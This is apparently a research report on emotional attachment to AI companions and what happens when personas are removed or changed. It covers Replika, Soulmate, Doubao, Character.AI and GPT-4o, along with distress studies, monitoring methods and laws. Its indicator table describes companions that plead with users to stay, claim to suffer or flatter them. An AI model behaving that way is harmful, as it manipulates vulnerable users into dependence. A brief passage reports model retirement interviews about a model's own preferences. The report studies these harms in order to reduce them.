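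The study is weaker evidence against the supporters than its title implies. Most empathy scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for one model to stand out. No human rated the replies, and the scoring system belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. The study also used the API, with a short standard instruction and no memory of earlier chats, so it may not have tested GPT-4o as people knew it in ChatGPT. And the replacement OpenAI offered paying customers was GPT-5.2, not GPT-5-mini.

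Empathy, as scored here, is also different from warmth. Suppose a woman says her manager has humiliated her again. One chatbot replies that this sounds painful and that her anger makes sense. Another says, "Oh no, not him again. Right, tell me everything." Both replies show understanding and might score 9, but she may much prefer talking to the second chatbot. OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and interaction style was the second most common reason in Wu's sample.

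The crisis detection result matters more for deciding what OpenAI should have done, even though it rests on a few scripted conversations. It supports moving people in danger to a model that is better at detecting a crisis, as the rerouting was meant to do. It is weaker support for taking GPT-4o away from everyone, particularly since the newer model gave riskier advice, and it doesn't justify giving users only 15 days' notice.

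Some supporters now want a solution that does not depend on OpenAI. On 7 October 2026, BlueBeba, a long-standing campaigner, proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that other people could run it. BlueBeba compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model and address the complaint that users had nothing of their own to keep. But OpenAI could then no longer withdraw the model or move a conversation elsewhere in a crisis, and a teenager like the one in the test could be talking to it with no other safeguard in place.

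## What happens to users when a persona is changed or removed?

When a company changes or removes a persona, many of the people attached to it grieve, and some describe the loss as a death. In the cases researchers have measured, distress in users' public posts rose immediately and partly eased within weeks. Researchers don't know whether anyone suffers lasting harm, because hardly any studies have followed users for longer than a month. GPT-4o's retirement led to the largest protest, but other cases provide more evidence of how the manner of removal affects users.

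### The Newton and the end of television series

After Apple discontinued the Newton in 1998, some of its owners carried on as a group. *Religiosity in the Abandoned Apple Newton Brand Community* (Muniz and Schau, 2005) reports that their religious stories, including some about the creator's return, helped keep the community and its values alive.

So a user community can survive after a company abandons its product. But Newton owners still had working machines, while people who lose an AI companion are more like television viewers, who depend on someone else to keep making the series.

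Cristel Russell and Hope Schau spent about a decade studying what happens when a television series ends. For *When narrative brands end* (2014), they joined in with viewers, interviewed them at length and analysed online forums. The research covered *All My Children*, *Entourage*, *Outrageous Fortune* and *The Sopranos*, with data spanning seven years, according to Eller College of Management's *Goodbye Mad Men, Hello Grief* (2015). Some fans missed the characters as if they had known them, while others missed the friends and relatives they had watched with every week. Fans coped by collecting mementos, watching old episodes, hoping for a film or blaming the writers and executives.

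A satisfying ending made the loss of a television series easier. Fans were often angry if they thought there were more stories to tell, and more positive if the series seemed to have stopped at the right time. Other viewers also helped people adjust, but *Grieving for Tony Soprano* (2013) reports that a group built around a series may break up when the series ends, leaving fans without the people who could have helped them.

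Most conversations with an AI companion have no planned ending. The service may close while a user is partway through telling her companion about an argument with her landlord. If people react to losing a companion as they do to losing a television character, an abrupt removal should be harder to accept than one with a planned farewell.

### Replika's update in February 2023

In February 2023 Replika's developer, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults well beyond Italy lost the feature, though users could still talk to their companions. Some took the change as a romantic rejection. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that they called their companions "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized."

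Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after this update, and did the same for ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the published study, which covered 54,861 posts from the 30 days on either side of each change. The researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

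| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after it | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

According to Boles, the study compared each forum with its own past rather than with an unaffected forum, so other events that month could have contributed to the rise in negative posts. Still, it is hard to think of one that would nearly triple their share in posts about Replika. The larger rise on Replika's forum fits the app's focus on intimacy. It may also reflect the lack of warning, since OpenAI had at least advertised GPT-5 beforehand.

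The mental health figures need more careful interpretation. They come from counting terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope" only in posts about losing an attachment, so someone who wrote that a companion had once helped them through a depression might be counted along with someone who had just become depressed.

The same series of studies included a survey of Replika users shortly after the update. According to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, people who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey can't establish whether the perceived change came before the distress, because people who already felt low might have been quicker to feel that their companion had changed.

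A theory in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) may help explain why removing one feature can make a companion seem like somebody else. Ru proposes that people judge whether an AI is still the same individual from three kinds of evidence: how they recognise it, how it usually behaves, and what it is to them in particular. They don't weigh these equally. A man who mostly discussed films with his Replika might hardly notice the update, but one who thought of his as a lover would find that she now refused him. The theory concerns robots and has not been tested on Replika users, but it fits their descriptions well.

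### Soulmate's last week

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 after about a week's notice, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compares 30 cases in which companies changed or ended AI companions. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described a complex emotional and technological experience and called it a metaphorical or literal death. Others took it more lightly, and a few said they were disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

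Many users prepared for the shutdown with their companions. 爱范儿 reports that some explained to the character what was about to happen, and some distanced themselves in advance. Others wrote a final scene in which they and the character sat on a sofa holding hands until the server went down. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that users also held digital funerals.

Most of Banks's participants also saved their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. How people understand the loss may affect whether they do this. Those who think the company deleted a file might want to restore a copy, and those who think the companion had to leave might see a new app as a place for it to go. Those who think it died might see a copy as an impostor. But most participants spoke of a death and most saved the persona, so at least some must have done both, and seeing the loss as a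 death did not rule out rebuilding. The answers were collected too early to show whether people were still content with the new version a few months later.

### China's rules and the removals of July 2026

On 10 April 2026 five Chinese government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The word "continuing" was not in the draft that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025, which covered emotional interaction of any duration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives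 customer service bots as an example of what the final measures leave out.

The measures prohibit providers from excessively indulging users, or inducing emotional dependence or addiction, to the detriment of users' real relationships. They also prohibit providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other intimate virtual relationships. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature based on interviews with more than ten users, reports both provisions. Latham & Watkins add that providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to elderly users.

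Neither provision bans companions for adults, but ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew their user-made characters on the day the measures took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). 爱范儿 attributes Doubao's decision to product changes as well as pressure to comply. The workload may also have influenced the decision. Doubao already had more than 8 million such characters in May 2024, and checking each one for signs that it encouraged dependence would have been far more work than removing the feature.

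Qwen offered no grace period. Doubao gave users three months, until 15 October, to save their data or move it to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, but they couldn't talk to their characters during that time. A graduate student whom 冷杉RECORD calls Xiaojing, apparently a Doubao user, saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before she would lose a character she had talked to for 673 days. She couldn't transfer any of their conversations because another user had created the character, and the version she rebuilt elsewhere talked incoherently. On the last night, she said goodnight to the original character as usual.

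Others missed their chance to say goodbye. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, knew the date but was too busy to think about it. She was discussing dinner with her companion when she received a system message that it had been deleted. Zhan Wei had been arranging matters after a death in her family. When she opened the app to talk about it, her companion had been gone for three days.

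Li, a 24-year-old student interviewed by Sixth Tone, at one point spent more than five hours a day with a character from the game *Genshin Impact*. She said he pulled her out of self-doubt and made her realise she was worth something. Another woman, Chen, modelled her companion on a former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She described this as an addiction that made her cling to the past, yet she was grief-stricken when it ended and said she would gladly pay to have it back.

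冷杉RECORD reports a very similar story about a woman it calls Yezi, who may be the same person. She paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and had a new version running within days. The new companion had lost its sense of time, so it no longer told her to go to bed, and it seemed to have no life of its own to talk about. She was happy anyway, because her companion was still there. If she is Chen, she gave Sixth Tone a gloomier account, in which none of the replacements felt the same, though she could have felt differently in different weeks.

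Users also helped each other. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free tool for exporting conversations. More than 200 people saved the instructions, and dozens wrote back that they had revived their companions.

Others fought the decision. They filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer platforms, gave the replacement apps bad reviews and refused to move their data. Many insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property. They had good reason to say this, because under a rule against emotional dependence, admitting heartbreak would have supported the removal. The complaints therefore probably understate how attached people were.

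These interviews can't show how common such grief was among Doubao's users, because journalists look for people with a story to tell. A rule against inducing dependence may protect people who have not yet formed an attachment, but the interviews suggest that the most dependent users suffer most when a company responds by removing every character at once.

### The sale of Character.AI

For seven weeks, Character.AI's users did not know whether their characters would survive. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, 爱范儿 reports, and lawsuits over child safety and copyright added to its costs. *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026) reported an early offer from Disney, but only for some intellectual property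 and legal claims. The company warned that the platform would shut down unless somebody bought the main business, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won its separate licence for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are resisting it. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it around the end of the year.

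If the court approves, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the AI models will move to the new owner. That is far better than a closure, although the new owner could still change the models or the safety rules. Do and colleagues report that users had already complained when Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, saying that characters became repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities.

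Accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer. The company barred these users from open-ended chat with companions in November 2025, and they may now also lose their records of those companions unless they export them in time.

### What makes a loss worse?

These cases differ in how much warning people had and what they could keep. The table also includes Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, whose maker closed after a funding round failed.

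| Case | Warning | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | None | The companion, without erotic role-play |
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | Whatever they saved themselves |
| Moxie | Some notice | Basic functions, through software called OpenMoxie |
| Doubao, 2026 | About 12 days, by one user's account | Saved chats and a character description to reuse elsewhere |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Seven weeks of uncertainty | For adults, everything, if the court approves the sale |

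Do and colleagues provide the only broad statistical comparison. For 19 of their 30 cases, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They also used three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for the effects of other events.

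On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% immediately after the change, compared with about 10% for anxiety and 6% for stress. These increases are modest. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The figures may be too high for ordinary updates, because the researchers included most changes only if users had visibly objected to them.

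What users lost mattered more than the size of the technical change. When a change removed something that supported the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to talk romantically, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 46%, and of loneliness by a further 35%, compared with changes that didn't. A company could therefore cause a great deal of distress without interrupting its service.

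Practical help also seemed to matter. The odds of loneliness rose by 49% more when a company offered none than when it offered some. Help could mean a way to export conversations, continued access to an old version, a refund, a farewell or mental health resources. Only eight of the 30 cases included any of these, so the data can't show which work.

Letting users transfer their companions is probably one of the more useful ways to help them, judging by how many tried to copy theirs. But a chat log preserves only part of what Ru thinks people use to recognise an individual. Yezi's new companion had the shared history but not all the old behaviour. That was enough for her, at least at first, but evidently not for Xiaojing, who had no history to transfer.

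The evidence on whether advance notice helps users is mixed. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between cases with and without adequate warning. Signs of depression grew slightly faster after poorly announced changes, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Their measure was crude because it counted a week's notice as adequate. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. Notice probably helps if people see it and have time to use it, but Cheng Yu and Zhan Wei did not.

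There is less direct evidence that a chance to say goodbye helps users. The television research suggests that a proper ending helps, and Soulmate's users made an effort to create one. Weeks later, Zhan Wei still regretted not having had a formal farewell. No study has compared similar users who did and did not get to say goodbye to a long-term companion.

It is also unclear how much the company's reason matters. Do and colleagues attributed 15 of their cases to safety or legal pressure, 11 to commercial circumstances and five to technical development, with one case counted twice, but they did not test whether the reason affected people's distress. They report that Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that reactions depended partly on who or what users held responsible, whether the change seemed final and how much control they felt they had. Li understood that Doubao faced business and regulatory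 pressures, but she objected to the bluntness of the shutdown.

A surviving community could help users as fellow viewers helped television fans. Groups that cover many products may be better placed to do this, because r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would still exist if any one app closed, while a forum for a single app might soon empty. But a community can also make things worse. In China, users spread unconfirmed claims that the removal was only temporary, and some refused to move their data. Newton owners could wait for their creator's return without losing anything, because their machines still worked, but a Doubao user who waited past 15 October lost the conversations as well as the persona.

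### Distress or lasting injury?

Much of the measured distress seems to fade. In Do and colleagues' model, the extra loneliness after changes without practical help shrank by almost 4% a day, which would remove it in about ten days. Stress also eased after the initial rise. Recovery took longer in the Replika posts. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that negative posts remained more common for close to a month.

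These figures describe whole forums rather than individual users. A forum can look calmer because its most upset users have stopped posting, even if none of them feels better. It can also look more upset because newcomers arrive to complain while the regulars are recovering. Researchers would have to follow the same individuals to tell whether users recovered or just left.

The language of grief is an unreliable guide to how badly someone has been hurt. *Understanding customer grief in brand relationships* applied a well-known model of the stages of grief to 4,080 online posts by customers after a change to a breakfast cereal. Anger is one of those stages, so a customer who is only angry about a recipe can appear to be grieving. Software can make similar mistakes. Do and colleagues trained a program to recognise suicidal expression from word patterns in a forum for suicidal people, and it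 might mistake a post saying that an update had "killed" somebody's companion for suicidal expression.

Users can also suffer serious harm without posting about it. Cheng Yu told nobody about her companion and posted nothing about losing it. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise this kind of grief and that people need acknowledgement to recover.

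Sadness for some weeks after losing a companion is distress, even when severe. Lasting injury would be something like a depression that continued for months and would not have happened without the removal. None of this research could detect that. Do and colleagues stopped after 14 days and De Freitas and colleagues after 30, while Banks questioned people within days of the closure. The Chinese interviews took place within about seven weeks and had no comparison group. These studies therefore can't show whether lasting injury is rare.

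Some people may even be better off in the long run. Giving up AI made participants in Zhao and colleagues' study slightly less lonely, though they had agreed to stop and few had used it for company. Chen thought her companion had kept her from getting over her former boyfriend. A year after its removal, she might be glad it was gone, or she might have spent the year looking for a replacement. To find out, researchers would need to question users before a planned removal and again six and twelve months later, and do the same with users of a similar app that had not changed. The company always knows the removal date, but researchers rarely learn it early enough to do this.

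## What should a developer monitor, and what can it do?

A developer should first test how its product treats people, then ask users how they are doing, and treat signs of trouble in user groups as a reason to look further. Product tests come first because they don't require reading anyone's conversations and they concern behaviour the developer can change. A developer that has to end a persona can offer notice, data export and a proper farewell, although there is little direct evidence about how well these work.

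### Indicators at three levels

Every indicator in the table can have an innocent explanation, so none proves harm on its own. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each indicator matters among AI users, not how serious a particular case would be.

| Level | Indicator | Data needed | Benign explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Failed attempts to cut down | Survey questions; limits that users set and then override | They changed their mind about stopping | Part of the definition of dependence, but rarely measured well |
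| Individual | Lost sleep | Survey questions; night-time use over several weeks | Shift work, insomnia or a new baby | Weak: users' own accounts |
| Individual | Less contact with people | Repeated surveys that include online friendships | Friends moved away, or exams are coming | Moderate for AI use in general, weak for companions |
| Group | Praise for isolation | Public posts, votes and replies | Relief at leaving an abusive family | Weak: nobody has linked it to members' later lives |
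| Group | Pressure on members who leave | Replies to farewell posts; interviews with former members | Friends are sad to see someone go | Weak: car clubs show pressure, but not in AI groups |
| Group | Shared delusions | Posts over time, read by a clinician; effects on daily life | Fiction, religion or a considered view about AI consciousness | Case records and chat logs; frequency unknown |
| Group | Advice to stop treatment | Posts about medication or therapy | A member describes a change agreed with a doctor | No counts, but one clear case deserves a response |
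| Product | Pleas to stay | Scripted goodbyes on the live app | The user wrote a clingy character | Good evidence that they prolong chats, little on dependence |
| Product | Claims of suffering | Scripted users who mention a new friend or a busy week | Fiction, or an honest answer about AI's inner life | Moderate that it happens, weak on its effects |
| Product | Flattery | Scripted users who are plainly in the wrong | The praise is deserved | Moderate: one trial found less satisfaction with human company |
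| Product | Price rises tied to a companion | Price history; what users lose if they stop paying | Running costs went up | Weak: individual complaints |

This section doesn't list hours of use as a sign of dependence because people can use a companion often without depending on it. Heavy use is still a sensible way for a developer to choose whom to survey.

Some of the product indicators are deliberate design features. Chen and Hiniker note that companions on the app Nika AI write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. An audit should therefore cover notifications, journals and payment screens as well as the chat.

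Chen and Hiniker also draw a comparison with dating apps, some of which tried to sell subscriptions by sending people teasing notices that somebody liked them. Match Group, a dating company that did this, is now under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A message in which a companion says it misses its user, followed by a request for payment, works in much the same way. This may be harder to prosecute, because it is harder for a regulator to check whether a chatbot misses anyone than whether a human admirer exists.

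### What developers measure now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimate: 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown these signs.

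OpenAI warned that the estimate could change substantially as its methods improved. Its July and September 2026 system cards (safety reports published with new models) include test scores for emotional reliance but no new estimate of how many people are affected.

OpenAI's figure is far below the 36% of companion users in the Elon survey who felt emotionally connected to an AI tool. It covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want recipes. It also depends on what people type, so it misses anyone who adores ChatGPT but never says so. And OpenAI was looking for something closer to dependence, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

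In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of emotional conversations with Claude. It used an automated tool that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read each one. About 2.9% of conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share of users. They also show what people wanted from a conversation, but don't measure whether they depended on it.

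OpenAI also runs an emotional-reliance test, which it says checks whether a model's replies follow the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. In October 2025, an updated GPT-5 followed those rules in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. But clinicians rating replies on mental health, reliance and suicide agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 97% figure is less precise than it looks.

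The newer tests use longer conversations, in which a simulated user responds to the model's replies and tries to draw it into a bad one. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rises and falls from one model to the next.

| Model | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

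OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop at GPT-5.5 is a good reason to repeat the test for every new model. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. The larger limitation is that these scores measure only the model's behavior, so a company could reach 100% without knowing whether any user had found it easier to cut down.

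### Why most flagged users could be false alarms

Suppose a developer builds a detector for heightened attachment. It catches 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of those who don't (its specificity). Both rates are invented for the example. If 0.15% of users are affected, a week's results for 100,000 users would look like this:

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
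|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flagged users, or 12%, are true cases. The same calculation can be written as a formula:

Share of flags that are correct = (0.90 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.12

The detector wrongly flags only a small share of unaffected people, but there are so many of them that, among 900 million users, it would wrongly flag about 9 million every week. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease.

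The detector in this example flags 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share, which is why a prevalence estimate needs published error rates. OpenAI's post doesn't give its system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how much such errors affect its 0.15% estimate.

A developer can raise the share of correct flags by monitoring groups in which the problem is more common. If 5% of a group were affected, 83% of the flags would be correct. Running a second detector with the same error rates on flagged users would raise the share from 12% to 92%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Both would probably flag a novelist writing love scenes. Privately asking flagged users whether they have tried to cut down would be a better second check, because it adds information that isn't in the chat.

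The developer's response after the first flag has to be acceptable to the 88% of flagged users who didn't need it. A polite question is acceptable, but locking the account or messaging a family member is not.

### Detectors find affection more easily than dependence

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested overreliance detection on 114 real chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out histories that were purely role-play. Three to five people read each history and marked any of 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as asking the AI for comfort or letting it decide whether a reaction was justified. They marked harm separately, and only if it was linked to the AI, so they would count distress because the companion seemed to have lost interest, but not sadness about a dying parent.

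At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm in 10.5%. The first figure is a weak measure of dependence because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which one user did by asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Sharing details of one's private life came next. Overreliance was concentrated in a few intense relationships, with five histories containing 61% of the user messages marked for it.

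The link between overreliance and harm also comes partly from how the two were defined. Nguyen and colleagues counted emotional dependence on the AI as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so the two were bound to appear together.

Three openly available language models then looked for each behaviour. In at least one set-up, they performed acceptably on 12 of the 14. They completely missed the two closest to dependence and displacement, which were compulsively returning to the AI and saying that there was no need to talk to other people. Human readers had found only one example of the first and five of the second, so this was a weak test of whether the models could detect them.

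People may seldom tell a companion that they can't stop using it. Dependence is more likely to show in what they do, such as deleting the app and reinstalling it two days later. A developer that relied only on chat detectors would therefore find many affectionate users but miss some dependent ones.

One in five of the test messages also showed the behaviour, an unusually high share. At that rate, 96% of the flags from the invented detector above would be correct, instead of 12%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results don't show how precise the models would be in ordinary traffic.

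### Helping people who are still using a companion

The table lists the main responses, including those for when a persona ends.

| Response | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | No published results on dependence | Irritation; easy to dismiss |
| Referral | Sensible in a crisis; effect on dependence unknown | Can feel like rejection; help may be unaffordable |
| Persona changes | Trials show that warmth and farewells affect users | Existing users may feel that the companion has gone |
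| Notice | Mixed; people must see it and have time to act | Weeks of running an old system, and of protest |
| Export | Many users want it; rebuilt companions often disappoint | Engineering work; a leaked file is very revealing |
| Legacy access | Postpones the loss, but nobody has compared outcomes | Computing and upkeep; old safety faults remain |
| Farewell design | Indirect; no trial with users | A scripted goodbye may seem false |

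ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI has not reported whether they help people who want to use it less. A reminder based on session length would interrupt someone happily writing a long story and miss someone who opens forty short chats a day. Letting users choose their own limit would probably work better. With the user's agreement, the developer could also record failed attempts to cut down.

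A referral can fail even when the advice is good. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study was struggling with her family, and her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A better referral would include something free she could use that day.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. Letting users choose the contact avoids the worst intrusions, but a false alarm could still reveal a relationship that the user had kept secret.

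Changes to a persona can be narrow. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps asking a companion to judge their life, the companion could ask for the user's own view before giving one. If a user describes the companion as their only support, it could mention other people. These changes don't affect the companion's affection or humour, and they do little harm if the detector was wrong.

Reducing warmth is a less targeted method. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that it would weaken attachment, but people who already love a companion might experience the change as Replika's users did in 2023. Setting the level of warmth before release and keeping it there would be safer. A developer can, however, remove pleas to stay without changing the rest of the character.

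Companies often have a commercial incentive to make their chatbots warmer. *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (Axios, 2025) warned that an update that made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. The update came about two weeks after OpenAI published its attachment estimate. OpenAI might reply that many customers had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and both concerns are reasonable.

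### Ending a persona safely

Software companies already have a routine for withdrawing tools that programmers rely on. Wu cites research recommending that a company first mark a feature as due for removal, warn its users and point them to alternatives, and only later remove it. Withdrawing a persona needs at least as much care, because the alternative may not be equivalent. The notice should appear in the conversation, so that users who never read company announcements will see it.

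In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues examined what makes the end of a relationship with an AI companion easier to accept. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of losing or leaving a companion, then read about 800 of the posts it found. People who thought the company had trapped an intact companion behind new restrictions often kept trying to rescue it, while those who thought the companion was gone for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

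People who had chosen to end the relationship seemed to find closure more easily. One had set firm rules against returning to the chat, sending one last message or looking for a replacement character. These people were presumably more ready to leave, so the comparison doesn't prove that giving users control causes better endings. It does support making deletion easy and letting people block their own return for a month.

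Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies let users keep their records in open, readable formats. But they also quote someone who kept loading old conversations into new systems, watched the character fail each time and felt addicted to the cycle. Other users want the record for its own sake, so a developer should still offer export, but it should say plainly that the file will not bring back the same character.

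Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed sample screens for a companion in the form of a cloud, which they chose because people know clouds don't last. When the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the companion suggests that their time together could end. It then reviews what the user has practised and helps them write a message to a real person. Other proposals include assessing an update's psychological effect before releasing it, and running the old and new versions side by side for a time.

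No study has tested these designs with users. The cloud might suit a product for practising social skills, but a widower who talks to his companion every evening could take the same suggestion as a rejection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some people have no human relationships to move on to, and that others may prefer an AI. A farewell is easier to justify when the persona has to end anyway.

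### Anthropic's retirement commitments

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment, quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, also covers future models with significant internal use. Anthropic said it still has to retire models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

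Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview were broadly neutral about its own retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic responded with a support page for people moving between models.

If a developer stores a retired model's weights instead of deleting them, it can bring the model back later. But users can't talk to a companion while its model is in storage, and the weights don't contain the companion's memories or instructions.

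Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full retirement process, by keeping it available to paying users. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models.

### What US companion laws require

California and New York passed laws on AI companions in 2025 that deal mainly with suicide risk and with reminders that the companion is not human.

| | California, Senate Bill 243 | New York, General Business Law, Article 47 |
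|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Disclosure | Tell users it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Tell users it is not human at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours of continued use |
| Suicide and self-harm | Maintain and publish a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Maintain a protocol to detect such statements and refer users to crisis services |
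| Known minors | Reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit content | No separate rules |
| Reporting | Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Other states took up companion bills in 2026, so a company that operates nationally may have further duties.

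The three-hour reminders won't reach most people, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only about 28 minutes a day. People also become attached while knowing that they are talking to software, so the disclosure probably does more to prevent deception than dependence.

Neither law requires a company to give notice, offer data export or arrange a farewell when it retires a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want rules like California's to cover endings as well. Unlike China's measures, neither law broadly prohibits encouraging dependence. Such a prohibition can lead companies to remove companions abruptly, so a duty to handle endings well might be a more useful addition.

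### Privacy and the policing of user groups

The strongest argument against monitoring is that it exposes what people most want to keep private. To find out whether somebody depends on a companion, a company may have to analyse conversations about sex, illness or a failing marriage. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the results could become permanent profiles, or that a company could use them to increase engagement. A company could also use them to identify its most attached users, who are the least likely to cancel after a price rise.

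Forum members who think the developer is watching for signs of illness may stop admitting that they are struggling, or move to a private group. Those most in need of help would then be harder to reach.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a label such as "overreliance" carries assumptions about how people ought to find support and intimacy. A woman whose disability keeps her at home may rely on an AI for good reasons that a healthy 25-year-old engineer wouldn't think of. Users like her should help decide what counts as a warning sign and what happens next.

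These objections are good reasons to limit monitoring, but they don't justify ignoring harm. Scripted tests can show whether a companion pleads, flatters or claims to suffer, without involving real users. A developer can also use voluntary surveys to ask users about their sleep, their friendships and any attempts to cut down their use. If it does analyse conversations, it should keep the results only briefly and bar staff who set prices or work on engagement from seeing them.

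In user groups, the developer should read only public posts, tell the moderators what it is doing and never match forum names to customer accounts. It should look for patterns that point to a fault in the product. If twenty people report in one week that their companions told them to stop taking medication, the developer needs to fix the model, which it can do without knowing who they are. An official forum or event, like those Harley-Davidson ran for its riders, would also let it ask members questions openly. This approach will miss some harm in private groups, but the developer should accept that in order to leave adults alone.

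### Can a company judge its own product?

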